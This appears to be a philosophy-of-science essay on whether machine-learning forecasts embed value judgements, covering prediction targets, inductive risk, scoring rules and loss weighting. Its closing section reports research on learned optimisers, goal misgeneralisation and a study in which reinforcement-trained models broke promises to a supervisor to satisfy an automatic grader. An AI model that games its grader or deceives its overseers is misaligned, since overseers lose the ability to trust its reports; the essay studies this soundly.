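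The team's purpose also mattered. They thought that reading digits had great practical value, and the obvious use was to sort mail, which people had done until then. The pictures came from mail handled by the Buffalo, New York, post office, so somebody had to judge that handwriting there was similar enough to handwriting elsewhere. The network made some of its mistakes on writing styles missing from its training data.

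Sterkenburg concludes that non-epistemic judgements are unavoidable in practice, but he bases this on how people build systems, not on underdetermination alone. He leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as moral and social values, and philosophers disagree about it. If convenience does belong there, the third step is true of every working forecaster, but partly for mundane reasons such as the need for a smooth loss function. Moral and social values are much easier to see in the choice of what to predict.

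### Choosing what to predict

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The program scored patients by their predicted medical costs, and those in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. The study compared these scores with the medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital.

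The cost forecasts were about equally good for Black and White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had about 26% more chronic conditions. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Their lower costs made them look healthier. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in health at the cut-off would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

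They then trained new models on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Choosing patients by a perfect forecast of next year's medical bills would still have missed many of the sickest. The choice to predict cost was therefore not an assumption needed to get from past data to a forecast. Sterkenburg likewise treats the choice of output as part of defining the learning problem, before underdetermination comes up, though he admits that the boundary is blurry in practice. This is a problem for the argument from prediction to values. Its third step is about the standards people use to choose between continuations of the data, but they make the clearest moral judgement earlier, when they choose which data to continue.

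A hospital makes a value judgement when it decides whether the program is meant to save money or to reach the sickest people. Once it has decided to reach the sickest, whether cost is a good stand-in for sickness is a factual question that researchers can check, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

A similar problem arises when past decisions have changed the outcomes in the record. Suppose the town has a sluice that diverts water into a meadow. The river has been very high on 20 days. The town flooded on one of the 16 days when the council opened the sluice, and on three of the four when it left the sluice shut. A model trained on all 20 days will forecast a 20% chance of a flood when the river is very high. That is the right number for residents who want to know what to expect if the council carries on as before. But the council, which is deciding whether to open the sluice, needs the chance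 of a flood with the sluice shut, which is 75% on this record. Even 75% is too low if the council tended to open the sluice on the most dangerous days.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models detect this problem. The researchers asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write forecasting programs for child welfare, healthcare and job training. In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child, so they need to know the risk if they don't investigate. But the records include many families whose risk may have changed because somebody investigated and offered services. The researchers varied the guidance in the request in seven ways and collected 9,240 responses. Another language model graded the responses, and one of the researchers checked samples of the grades.

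The table shows how often the programs estimated the risk without intervention when the request gave no hint about the problem.

| Task | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models tested in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on job training because that dataset is famous among researchers who study cause and effect. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. When the request described in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the forecasts, the newer models chose the right target in 448 of 450 responses, and the older ones in a little over half.

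For the newer models, a plain description of the setting was nearly always enough. This fits the sluice example, where the council's purpose determines which question to ask and the remaining work is to answer it correctly. The healthcare task also used cost as a stand-in for medical need, and a program could pass the test without correcting that.

### Whose judgements are they?

In all of these cases except the last, people made the judgements, which fits Sterkenburg's focus on engineers' choices. Johnson asks a more ambitious question, whether values are part of "the very operation of algorithmic decision-making", but when she applies her arguments to machine learning, she too writes about engineers' decisions.

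An algorithm can itself contribute to a bad result, whatever people intended. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, distinguishes who is responsible for a bias from where in the system it is. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer for lessons to start. Stinson counts the sorting rule itself as a source of the unfairness, although nobody meant to disadvantage these children. This is a good reason to say that a rule can be biased, but not to think that it has desires.

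*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* goes a little further and says that machine learning systems "have values too", but its argument is more cautious than that phrase. Models that classify tumours well are often too complex for biologists to extract a mechanism from them, so biologists who rely on them tend to put classification ahead of explanation. The models therefore push their users towards some aims and away from others. A narrow bridge similarly pushes lorry drivers towards some routes and away from others, and in both cases the values at stake are those of the people who have to adapt.

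Language models that choose prediction targets are a harder case. In an Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the experimenters had randomly assigned their AI agent to favour. The agent's recommendation came from the experimenters' instructions. But nobody told the models in the child-welfare task to ignore the effect of past investigations, and a user who accepted their code might never learn that there had been a choice. Sterkenburg looks for values in the engineer's choices, and this user's only choice may have been to let the language model write the program.

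## Does a forecast require weighing the costs of error?

An engineer with the right target and sensible beliefs about the river can still be wrong about tomorrow, and one kind of mistake may do far more harm than the other. Inductive risk is the chance of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. Brown calls the argument from inductive risk the most influential, and arguably the strongest, case against the value-free ideal. Even if everyone agreed on how to learn from the past, the evidence would fall short of proof, and someone would have to decide how much was enough.

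Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version of the argument. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

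Rudner was not impressed by an older argument that scientists make value judgements when they choose what to study. Critics could reply that this choice comes before the science, much as choosing to predict cost rather than illness comes before any question about how to continue the data. Deciding that the evidence is sufficient is harder to treat as separate from the science, because a scientist who never decided this would never reach a conclusion.

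The siren's threshold depends on the harm each kind of error does. It is F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed flood. Suppose a care home and a riverside car park use the same forecast. For the care home, a missed flood is 20 times as bad as a needless evacuation, so the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. For the car park, a missed flood is 10 times as bad as moving the cars for nothing, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. If the chance of a flood is 5%, the care home should evacuate and the cars should stay where they are.

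### Reporting the probability instead

An engineer who could only accept or reject the hypothesis that the river will flood would fail one of these two users. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used cases like this to reply to Rudner. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor may want to inject a child with it and a vet may want to inject a pet monkey, and a scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which use to have in mind. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to everybody would be wrong for the vet. A law of physics is relevant to so many decisions that nobody could work out the consequences of accepting it by mistake. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh the consequences of error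 for themselves.

People can act on a hypothesis without accepting it. Jeffrey describes a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon of skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the skater should skate, even though he or she has not concluded that the ice will hold.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that settling on a probability of 5% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But then it seems they must report how probable it is that the probability is 5%, and so on without end. Brown calls this the "downstream regress" and thinks that inductive risk never quite disappears from it, because no step is ever certain.

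For a single decision, the regress ends quickly. Suppose the engineer thinks 3% and 7% are equally likely to be the right figure. The overall chance of a flood is then 5%, and the care home's expected costs are the same as if the engineer were sure of 5%. The uncertainty matters only if somebody can reduce it. If the engineer could find out within the hour which figure is right, the care home would evacuate at 7% and stay put at 3%. Evacuating now has an expected cost of 0.95F and waiting for the answer has one of 0.765F, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay itself costs less than the difference. Rudner was therefore right that somebody must decide when to stop checking, and that this decision depends on the costs of error, but it doesn't follow that those costs should affect the number the engineer then reports.

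How far Jeffrey believed in the proposal is debatable. Later writers usually cite it as a defence of value-free science, and *Individual values and inductive risk* defends it again using Bayesian models of belief. Jeffrey reached it by keeping Rudner's reasoning but dropping the premise that scientists accept hypotheses. He did not present it as "a fully satisfactory position". It required a theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, which nobody had. It also looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Jeffrey considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious and allowed that the difficulties "may be fatal". A footnote adds that even in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, choosing the rule that turns evidence into probabilities was a practical decision. But this is the problem of priors again,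 which would exist even if mistakes had no bad consequences.

Isaac Levi, another American philosopher, answered Rudner differently in 1960. Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that deciding what to believe is separate from deciding how to act, and that only the second depends on moral or practical consequences. An engineer could believe that the river will stay within its banks and still advise the care home to evacuate, just as people insure houses they believe won't burn down. Levi and Jeffrey can't both be right about what scientists do, but if either is right, Rudner's conclusion doesn't follow.

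The philosopher Gregor Betz suggested in 2013 that scientists could weaken their claims until no reasonable doubt remained. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, gives an example of what this might lead to, a report that some data provide evidence that a chemical "might possibly be carcinogenic". A regulator could do little with such a report. Elliott and Brown both conclude that scientists have to trade usefulness against safety from error, and that deciding how much to hedge is itself a value judgement. This objection works well against vague hedges but less well against probabilities. A forecast of 5% is more useful than a bare verdict because it gives the care home and the car park a probability they couldn't recover from the verdict, and each can use it to reach its own decision.

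### Choices made along the way

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that inductive risk also arises earlier in research, when scientists choose their methods, describe their data and interpret their results. Her examples come from studies in which researchers gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, to find out whether they cause cancer. The researchers had to choose how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats to count as real. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline spots on slides of rat liver were tumours. Somebody then had to judge whether dioxins are harmless below a certain dose. At each point, a lenient choice can make a dangerous chemical look safe, so people may fall ill, while a strict one can make a safe chemical look dangerous, so factories may face needless rules.

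In Brown's reconstruction, Douglas argues that scientists have the same moral duties as everyone else, so they ought to consider the harm their mistakes could foreseeably do. The argument therefore applies only where mistakes have foreseeable consequences outside science, as they do in nearly all of a flood forecaster's work.

A pathologist could avoid making some of these choices by reporting them instead. Suppose that of 50 dosed rats, eight have clear tumours and another six have borderline spots. The pathologist can report a tumour rate of between 16% and 28% and let regulators consider what would follow from either figure. Elliott and Brown reply that research involves far too many such choices for scientists to hand them all over.

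The engineer has the same problem with the town's records. Suppose they contain 200 days like today. The street flooded on eight of them, and on another four the gauge failed in a storm and nobody wrote down what happened. Counting those four days as dry gives a forecast of 4%, and counting them as floods gives 6%. The care home's threshold of 4.8% lies in between, so how the engineer counts the four days determines whether the residents spend tonight in a school hall. The engineer could report both figures to the council, but ten choices like this, with two options each, would produce 1,024 combinations, more than a council would want to see. Winsberg has made a similar point about climate models, which depend on years of decisions by many people.

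This makes it impractical to hand over every choice, but it doesn't show that the engineer should make those choices with the care home in mind. The engineer can ask what probably happened on the four missing days. If residents' memories suggest that two of them were floods, the best estimate is 5%. Leaning towards caution would be a mistake if the care home then applied its own threshold, because the harm of a missed flood would be counted twice, as it was when the town also weighted the loss function. It would also skew the car park's forecast for the care home's benefit. Inductive risk gives the engineer a much stronger reason to look harder for residents who remember those days than to lean one way before finding them.

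All of this assumes that people receive the number and use it properly. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. An engineer may privately think the chance is 5% but have to fill in a form that offers only "low", "moderate" and "high". Ticking one of these is much closer to accepting a hypothesis, especially if the engineer knows that the residents won't be woken if the answer is "low".

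### One forecast for many users

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) draws a distinction in economics similar to Jeffrey's, treating prediction and judgement as separate inputs to a decision. Prediction provides information about the state of the world, and judgement is the effort of working out how good or bad each action would be in each state.

In their model, a prediction can be useless to someone who has not judged how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose a family can stay at home, which is worth 0 to them, or take a boat trip, which they would either enjoy (+1) or hate (−1). The day is equally likely to be calm or windy. They haven't thought about whether they would enjoy the trip in either kind of weather, and the chance that they would is 1/2 for each. A weather forecast alone is worth nothing to them, because they still don't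 know whether they would like the trip. If they think it over but have no forecast, the trip is worth taking only if they would enjoy it in both kinds of weather, which has a probability of 1/4, so thinking alone is worth 0.25. If they do both, they can take the trip only when they would enjoy it, which is half the time, so the combination is worth 0.5. The forecast therefore adds 0.25 once they know what they like.

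Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can supply judgement, and in 2017 they saw no way for an AI to work out what a person wants. But prediction and judgement would still be different inputs if a second program supplied the judgement.

Computer scientists have asked whether one trained predictor can serve all its users when nobody knows in advance how much each kind of error will matter to them. A predictor that gave the true probabilities could, because each user could apply their own threshold. Real predictors only approximate those probabilities, and an approximation that suits one user may be bad for another.

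Suppose a town has 1,000 days of records. The river was rising on 200 days, 80 of which had floods, and steady on 800 days, 20 of which had floods. A simple predictor always forecasts 10%, the overall flood rate. A more detailed one forecasts 40% on rising days and 2.5% on steady days. Both are calibrated, meaning that for each percentage they forecast, floods occur on that percentage of the days. The table gives the total cost over the 1,000 days, in units of one false alarm, for people who apply their own threshold to a forecast and for someone who ignores forecasts and warns whenever the river is rising.

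| A missed flood is | Forecast always 10% | Forecast 40% or 2.5% | Warn whenever rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| as bad as a false alarm | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 10 times as bad | 900 | 320 | 320 |
| 50 times as bad | 900 | 900 | 1,120 |

The constant forecast is calibrated, but a user for whom a missed flood is 10 times as bad as a false alarm would do much better ignoring it. The detailed forecast is at least as good as the simple rule for every user.

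Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced the name "omnipredictor" for predictors with this property in 2021. Let L be a collection of loss functions, one for each kind of user, and C a collection of rules for acting. A predictor is an omnipredictor for L and C if, for every loss in L and every rule in C,

average loss from acting on the forecast ≤ average loss from following the rule + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for error. "Acting on the forecast" means taking whichever action would have the lowest expected loss if the forecast were the true chance. For the siren, that is the threshold rule. A new user can work it out from their own loss function, without more data or more training.

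Gopalan and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for a wide class of losses, roughly those that are convex and don't change too abruptly. Multicalibration requires that the predictor be calibrated and that, among days with the same forecast, each rule's recommendation be unrelated to whether a flood comes. The constant forecast of 10% fails the second requirement because it is the same every day, while floods are much more common when the river is rising.

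The proof is short if the warning is either on or off and we ignore ε. Among days with a forecast of 5%, if a rule's warnings are unrelated to the floods, then floods occur on 5% of the days with a warning and 5% of the days without one. The rule's expected cost is therefore 0.95F on each day it warns and 0.05M on each day it doesn't. Applying the threshold always results in the smaller of these two costs, so the rule can't do better. The same reasoning works for every other forecast.

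One set of forecasts can serve many users with different loss functions, with little added loss for each. In 2025 Princewill Okoroafor, Robert Kleinberg and Michael Kim gave a method for forecasting day by day in which each user's total shortfall after T days, compared with the best of N rules, grows roughly as √(T log N). That is close to the best possible rate even for a single loss function known in advance.

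Someone still has to make choices when building an omnipredictor. It only has to match the rules in C, so the choice of C is an inductive bias. If none of those rules uses the water level, the predictor may not use it either. The users must also care about the same outcome. A predictor of floods in the high street won't work for the caravan site, whatever threshold people there set. And even a small shortfall ε may matter a lot to some users. If a missed flood is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a daily shortfall of a thousandth of a missed flood is as bad as a false alarm every day. Whoever decides how accurate the predictor must be therefore needs some idea of the stakes, so that part of Rudner's argument still holds.

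### Verdicts without probabilities

Many programs output a verdict without a probability, so users can't apply their own weighting of the errors. The builders of the medical classifiers that Karaca discusses assign a penalty to each kind of misclassification, and the learning algorithm looks for the rule with the lowest total penalty. A builder who leaves out the penalties still weighs the errors, because counting them equally treats a miss as exactly as bad as a false alarm, which sets the threshold at 50%. In the town with 1,000 days of records, a program whose only input is whether the river is rising makes the fewest errors by never issuing a warning. It is then right on 90% of days, compared with 86% if it warns whenever the river rises.

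Johnson argues that a program that detects people in images could be 75% accurate and still be acceptable, though inconvenient, for switching on the lights in an office, but it would need to be nearly perfect in a self-driving car. Johnson adds that most programs in use classify things or automate decisions, so Jeffrey's reply would apply to few of them even if it were correct.

More AI systems could leave the costs of error to their users if their builders published probabilities. Many classifiers compute a score and then compare it with a cut-off. Builders could give users the score, but it would have to be a real probability. A council's flood model that gives flood days ten times the weight outputs 53% when the chance of a flood is 10%. Anyone who knows about the weighting can undo it, because 53% is odds of about 10 to 9, and dividing these by ten gives odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. Users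 who don't know about the weighting can't separate the council's costs from the river's behaviour.

Even a calibrated score can leave a moral dispute unsettled. COMPAS is a program that American judges use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, as Johnson recounts, the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 cases and found the program almost twice as likely to falsely label Black defendants as future criminals as White defendants. Researchers then showed that, unless two groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, a score can't be calibrated for both groups and have equal rates of false positives and of false negatives. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60% of those with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do. If 50 people in one group have high scores, they include 20 of its 60 non-reoffenders, or 33%. If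 only 20 people in the other group have high scores, they include 8 of its 72 non-reoffenders, or 11%. A high score implies the same 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, but someone who won't reoffend is three times as likely to get one in the first group. Johnson treats the argument over which kind of equality matters most as an argument about inductive risk, since a false label may do more harm to people whom the justice system already treats worse. The makers of COMPAS could reply, like Jeffrey, that they only supply scores and that judges make the decisions, but Johnson cites evidence that the scores sway judges' rulings.

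Inductive risk therefore supports the third step for systems that output verdicts or set off actions, and for people who decide that a predictor is accurate enough to use. Each such system contains some ratio between M and F, even if its builders never thought about one. Inductive risk gives much less support to the claim that a probability expresses a value judgement. Two engineers who disagree about how bad a missed flood would be can both forecast 5%, and their disagreement gives neither a reason to change the number. Assistant models give verdicts more often than it may seem. For example, a model that tells a driver the riverside road will be fine tonight has given a verdict, and nobody at the company may have chosen the ratio between M and F that it implies.

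## Does training for accuracy give a system something it values?

An engineer who leaves the costs of error to the users still has to choose how the learning algorithm measures errors. Two loss functions are standard. The Brier score is the average squared loss, which the flood engineer has used from the start. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the one developers use to train base models. For a forecast p, the losses are:

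| | Flood | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss (Brier) | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Log loss | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |

A forecast of a 1% chance of flooding, on a day when it floods, has a squared loss of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. Lowering the forecast to 0.1% raises the squared loss only slightly, to 0.998, but raises the log loss to 6.9. A forecast of zero has an infinite log loss.

Squared loss and log loss are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the chance of a flood is q and the forecast is p. The expected squared loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the loss is lowest there. The expected log loss has slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when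 p is above q, so it is also lowest at p = q.

Some natural measures of error fail this test. If the loss were the distance between forecast and outcome, the expected loss of a forecast p on a day with a 5% chance of flooding would be 0.05 + 0.9p, so the best forecast would be zero. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, someone who gave each colour a one-third chance has a total error of 4/3 by this measure, while someone who gave each colour no chance has an error of only 1. Levinstein points out that it is hard to rule out such measures just by thinking about what "accurate" means.

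### The costs inside a score

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) showed that one method covers both proper scores and comparisons of forecasters on any simple choice between two actions. Each user of a flood forecast has a threshold c, which depends on how bad a missed flood is compared with a false alarm. We can scale each user's losses so that a false alarm has a loss of c and a missed flood has a loss of 1 − c.

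Suppose the forecast is p and the river floods. Everyone whose threshold is above p failed to act, and each of them loses 1 − c. If we add up these losses over all thresholds and give each threshold a weight of 2, the total is

∫ 2(1 − c) dc from p to 1 = (1 − p)²,

which is the squared loss. If we give each threshold a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) instead, the total is

∫ (1/c) dc from p to 1 = −ln p,

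which is the log loss. The same weights produce the right losses for dry days. In general, any set of non-negative weights gives a proper score, and every proper score, apart from some badly behaved ones, comes from such a set. This also explains why the scores are proper. Each user does best by acting on the true probability, whatever their threshold, so no weighted sum of their losses can favour a different forecast.

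The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. The log score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%.

Levinstein uses this result to address a dispute among philosophers who think accuracy is the only thing that makes a belief good as a belief. There are infinitely many proper scores for measuring accuracy. Some of these philosophers say that the choice of score expresses a person's epistemic values, and others say that one score, usually Brier's, is correct. On Levinstein's account, the right score for someone depends on which decisions they expect to face and how much will be at stake. The Brier score suits a person who will be offered a bet at a price picked at random. For the chance that your house burns down, something closer to the log score is better, because you would want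 very different insurance at 1% than at 0.01%. Even the log score is not quite right there, since almost nobody would act differently if the chance were one in a million rather than one in ten million.

Levinstein allows that someone may still find a purely epistemic reason to use proper scores. But if the practical account is correct, even a standard measure of accuracy contains a guess about how much harm errors will do. This seems to revive the case for the third step of the argument from prediction to values, the claim that the standards behind a forecast are value judgements. How much this matters depends on how good the forecasts are.

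### Two wrong forecasts

Suppose the true chance of a flood tomorrow is 5%. Model A forecasts 0.1% and model B forecasts 15%. The first two rows of the table show how much each model's expected loss exceeds that of a model that forecasts 5%. The last two show the expected harm to a user who applies their own threshold to the forecast, with the harm of one false alarm as the unit.

| | Model A (0.1%) | Model B (15%) |
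|---|---|---|
| Excess squared loss | 0.0024 | 0.0100 |
| Excess log loss | 0.148 | 0.051 |
| Cost if a missed flood is 9 times as bad as a false alarm | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Cost if a missed flood is 50 times as bad | 2.50 | 0.95 |

Under the Brier score, the excess loss is (p − q)², which is 0.049² for A and 0.1² for B. Under the log score, it is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which for A is 0.05 × ln 50 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.999), or 0.148. A's excess loss is therefore about a quarter of B's under the Brier score but about three times B's under the log score.

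The town's siren sounds when the predicted chance of a flood is above 10%, so it stays silent if the council uses A and sounds if it uses B. At the council's nine-to-one ratio, silence is the better choice, so A is the better model for the town. If a missed flood were 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 2% and B would be better. The two models are equally good when a missed flood is 19 times as bad. At very low ratios neither model leads to a warning, and at very high ratios both do, so it doesn't matter which one the council uses.

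Model A causes mistakes only for users with thresholds between 0.1% and 5%, who should act but don't. Model B causes mistakes only for those between 5% and 15%, who act when they shouldn't. The second range is wider, so B does worse when all thresholds count equally, but the log score gives so much weight to very low thresholds that A does worse under it.

A third model that said 5% would have no excess loss on either score, and nobody could improve on its forecast without knowing more about tomorrow. If a model can match the true probability, the engineer can train it on either score and get the same forecasts. The penalties in the score affect the forecasts only when the model has to be wrong somewhere, by influencing where it is wrong.

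Every real model must be wrong somewhere. *Every pooling rule has its world*, a 2026 paper on ways of combining several people's probabilities, notes that the two scores can rank the same methods differently. One response is to choose the weights openly. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) take up medical statisticians' complaint that the Brier score averages over thresholds no doctor would use. They propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. On our flood day, a score with that range would count no error against A, while a score covering 1% to 5% would count none against B. Whoever sets the range makes a judgement about the users, which others can see and dispute.

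Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, the most common way to evaluate such classifiers was accuracy, the percentage of correct verdicts. Accuracy can't distinguish A from B, because both forecasts are below 50% and so count as "dry".

### Does doubling a weight create a preference?

Some researchers think the choice of loss function determines whether a predictor has preferences. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a plan by the research organisation LawZero for a predictor without goals. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. They say a classifier trained with log likelihood (the log loss with its sign reversed) is not goal-directed, because its objective is "a natural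 consequence of making observations". But they say a classifier that "artificially places double the weight on one class" "does have a ...".

There is a good argument that log loss can be justified without considering the consequences of errors. Adding log losses amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the model with the lowest total log loss is the one that gave the whole record the highest probability. Suppose one day in a record of 20 flooded. Model A, which put the chance of a flood at 0.001 each day, gives this record a probability of 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.001. Model B, which put the chance at 0.15, gives it 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹, or about 0.007. Someone who began by thinking A and B equally likely to be right should now think B about seven times as likely as A. This follows from the rules of probability, however much damage a flood would do. Log loss can also be written as a weighted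 sum over decisions, but people who use it did not necessarily choose it for those weights.

Doubling the loss on flood days changes the best forecast even for a model that can match any probability. Where the chance of a flood is 5%, the best forecast becomes 2 × 0.05/(2 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 9.5%, and making the model larger won't correct this. Switching from one proper score to another would leave the best forecast at 5%. An engineer who cares more about missed floods could avoid the distortion by putting more weight on low thresholds instead of on flood days. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends this kind of uneven weighting for medical predictions when people know something about how much harm each kind of error does. The resulting score is still proper, so a model that can match the truth will still forecast 5%.

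The contrast is much less clear for a model of limited capacity. Suppose the engineer must run the forecaster on a cheap device that can display only two values, 0.1% and 15%, and the learning algorithm selects which one to display on each kind of day. The table shows how high the true chance of a flood must be for 15% to have the lower expected loss.

| Loss function | The device shows 15% when the true chance is above |
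|---|---|
| Squared loss | 7.6% |
| Squared loss, flood days counted twice | 3.9% |
| Log loss | 3.1% |

Replacing the squared loss with the log loss changes the device's forecasts more than counting floods twice does. With the siren set at 10%, the device trained on plain log loss sounds it as if a missed flood were 31 times as bad as a false alarm. The device trained on squared loss with floods counted twice acts as if a missed flood were about 24 times as bad. If counting floods twice gives the second device a preference, it is hard to see why the log loss doesn't give the first device one too.

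As Fornasiere and colleagues could reply, the log loss at least treats the two classes alike, because it penalises a 1% forecast before a flood exactly as much as a 99% forecast before a dry day. But the plain squared loss treats them alike too, and the two losses still differ on every day with a true chance of flooding between 3.1% and 7.6%. The argument from probability favours the log loss, but the form given above assumed that one of the candidate models was right. When none is, minimising the log loss still selects the model that makes the record most probable, but that may not be the model whose errors do least harm.

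The second half of the claim has a further problem, which doesn't depend on capacity. Suppose the town's archivist kept the records of all the flood days but threw away half of the dry ones to save space. A model trained on the remaining records with plain log loss will forecast a 9.5% chance of flooding where the real chance is 5%. The engineer can bring the forecast back to 5% by counting each dry day twice, in which case the doubled weight serves accuracy.

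An engineer in the next town, on a similar river with a complete archive, could use plain log loss and get the same formula. If doubling a weight gave a model a preference, only one of these two identical formulas would have one. The word "artificially" may be meant to exclude cases like the archivist's, but then the difference lies in the engineer's reason for the weight, which isn't in the formula. Even when an engineer doubles the weight on floods out of caution, the caution is the engineer's. The trained model gives higher probabilities of flooding, but it doesn't rank a flood as better or worse than a dry day.

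### What training selects for

Boge describes people putting an objective into a machine through its loss function, but the machine need not have that objective after training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between what a system is optimised to do, its purpose, and what it optimises for, its goal. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in the bottle because somebody looked for a shape that would do so, but it has no goal because it isn't looking for anything itself.

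By their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for numbers that give a low loss. They say that image-classifying networks generally aren't, although training selected those networks for low error. The flood model isn't an optimiser either, because it puts two measurements into a formula and gives the answer.

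A large network could develop an internal search if searching helped it do well in training. Its objective might then differ from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected human beings for passing on their genes but produced people who care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children. They admit it is unclear whether an internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

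Alex Turner made a related argument about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and a number called the reward strengthens whatever led to good results. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. This doesn't automatically make the robot want the button pressed.

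Turner argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, a robot that heads for red objects will do as well as one that heads for bins or one that wants the button pressed. Turner adds that a similar point applies to losses. A low loss on the record shows that training found a formula that fits the record, but it doesn't show whether the formula aims at a low loss.

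Experiments support the view that the training objective does not determine a system's goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Brown and Young (2026) studied this more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and gave some of them a second object to find in a later stage of training. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Many of the objects were ones the agent had never been trained to find. For example, an agent trained on red crosses might have to choose between a red ring and a black cross, when its training had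 not rewarded either choice over the other.

The agents' choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, then used the scores to predict the agent's other choices. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Tastes from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second rewarded something else, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final ranking. These agents had preferences in the thin sense that anyone could infer a ranking from their choices, but the reward function did not contain that ranking.

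Training can also produce a system that tracks whatever is scoring it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, without any safety training. Two copies of each version were trained further on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents gave the grader and the leadership different preferences because a model told only about the grader might assume that everyone wanted the same thing.

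Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of harmless coding style choices, the models also generally sided with the grader more as training went on.

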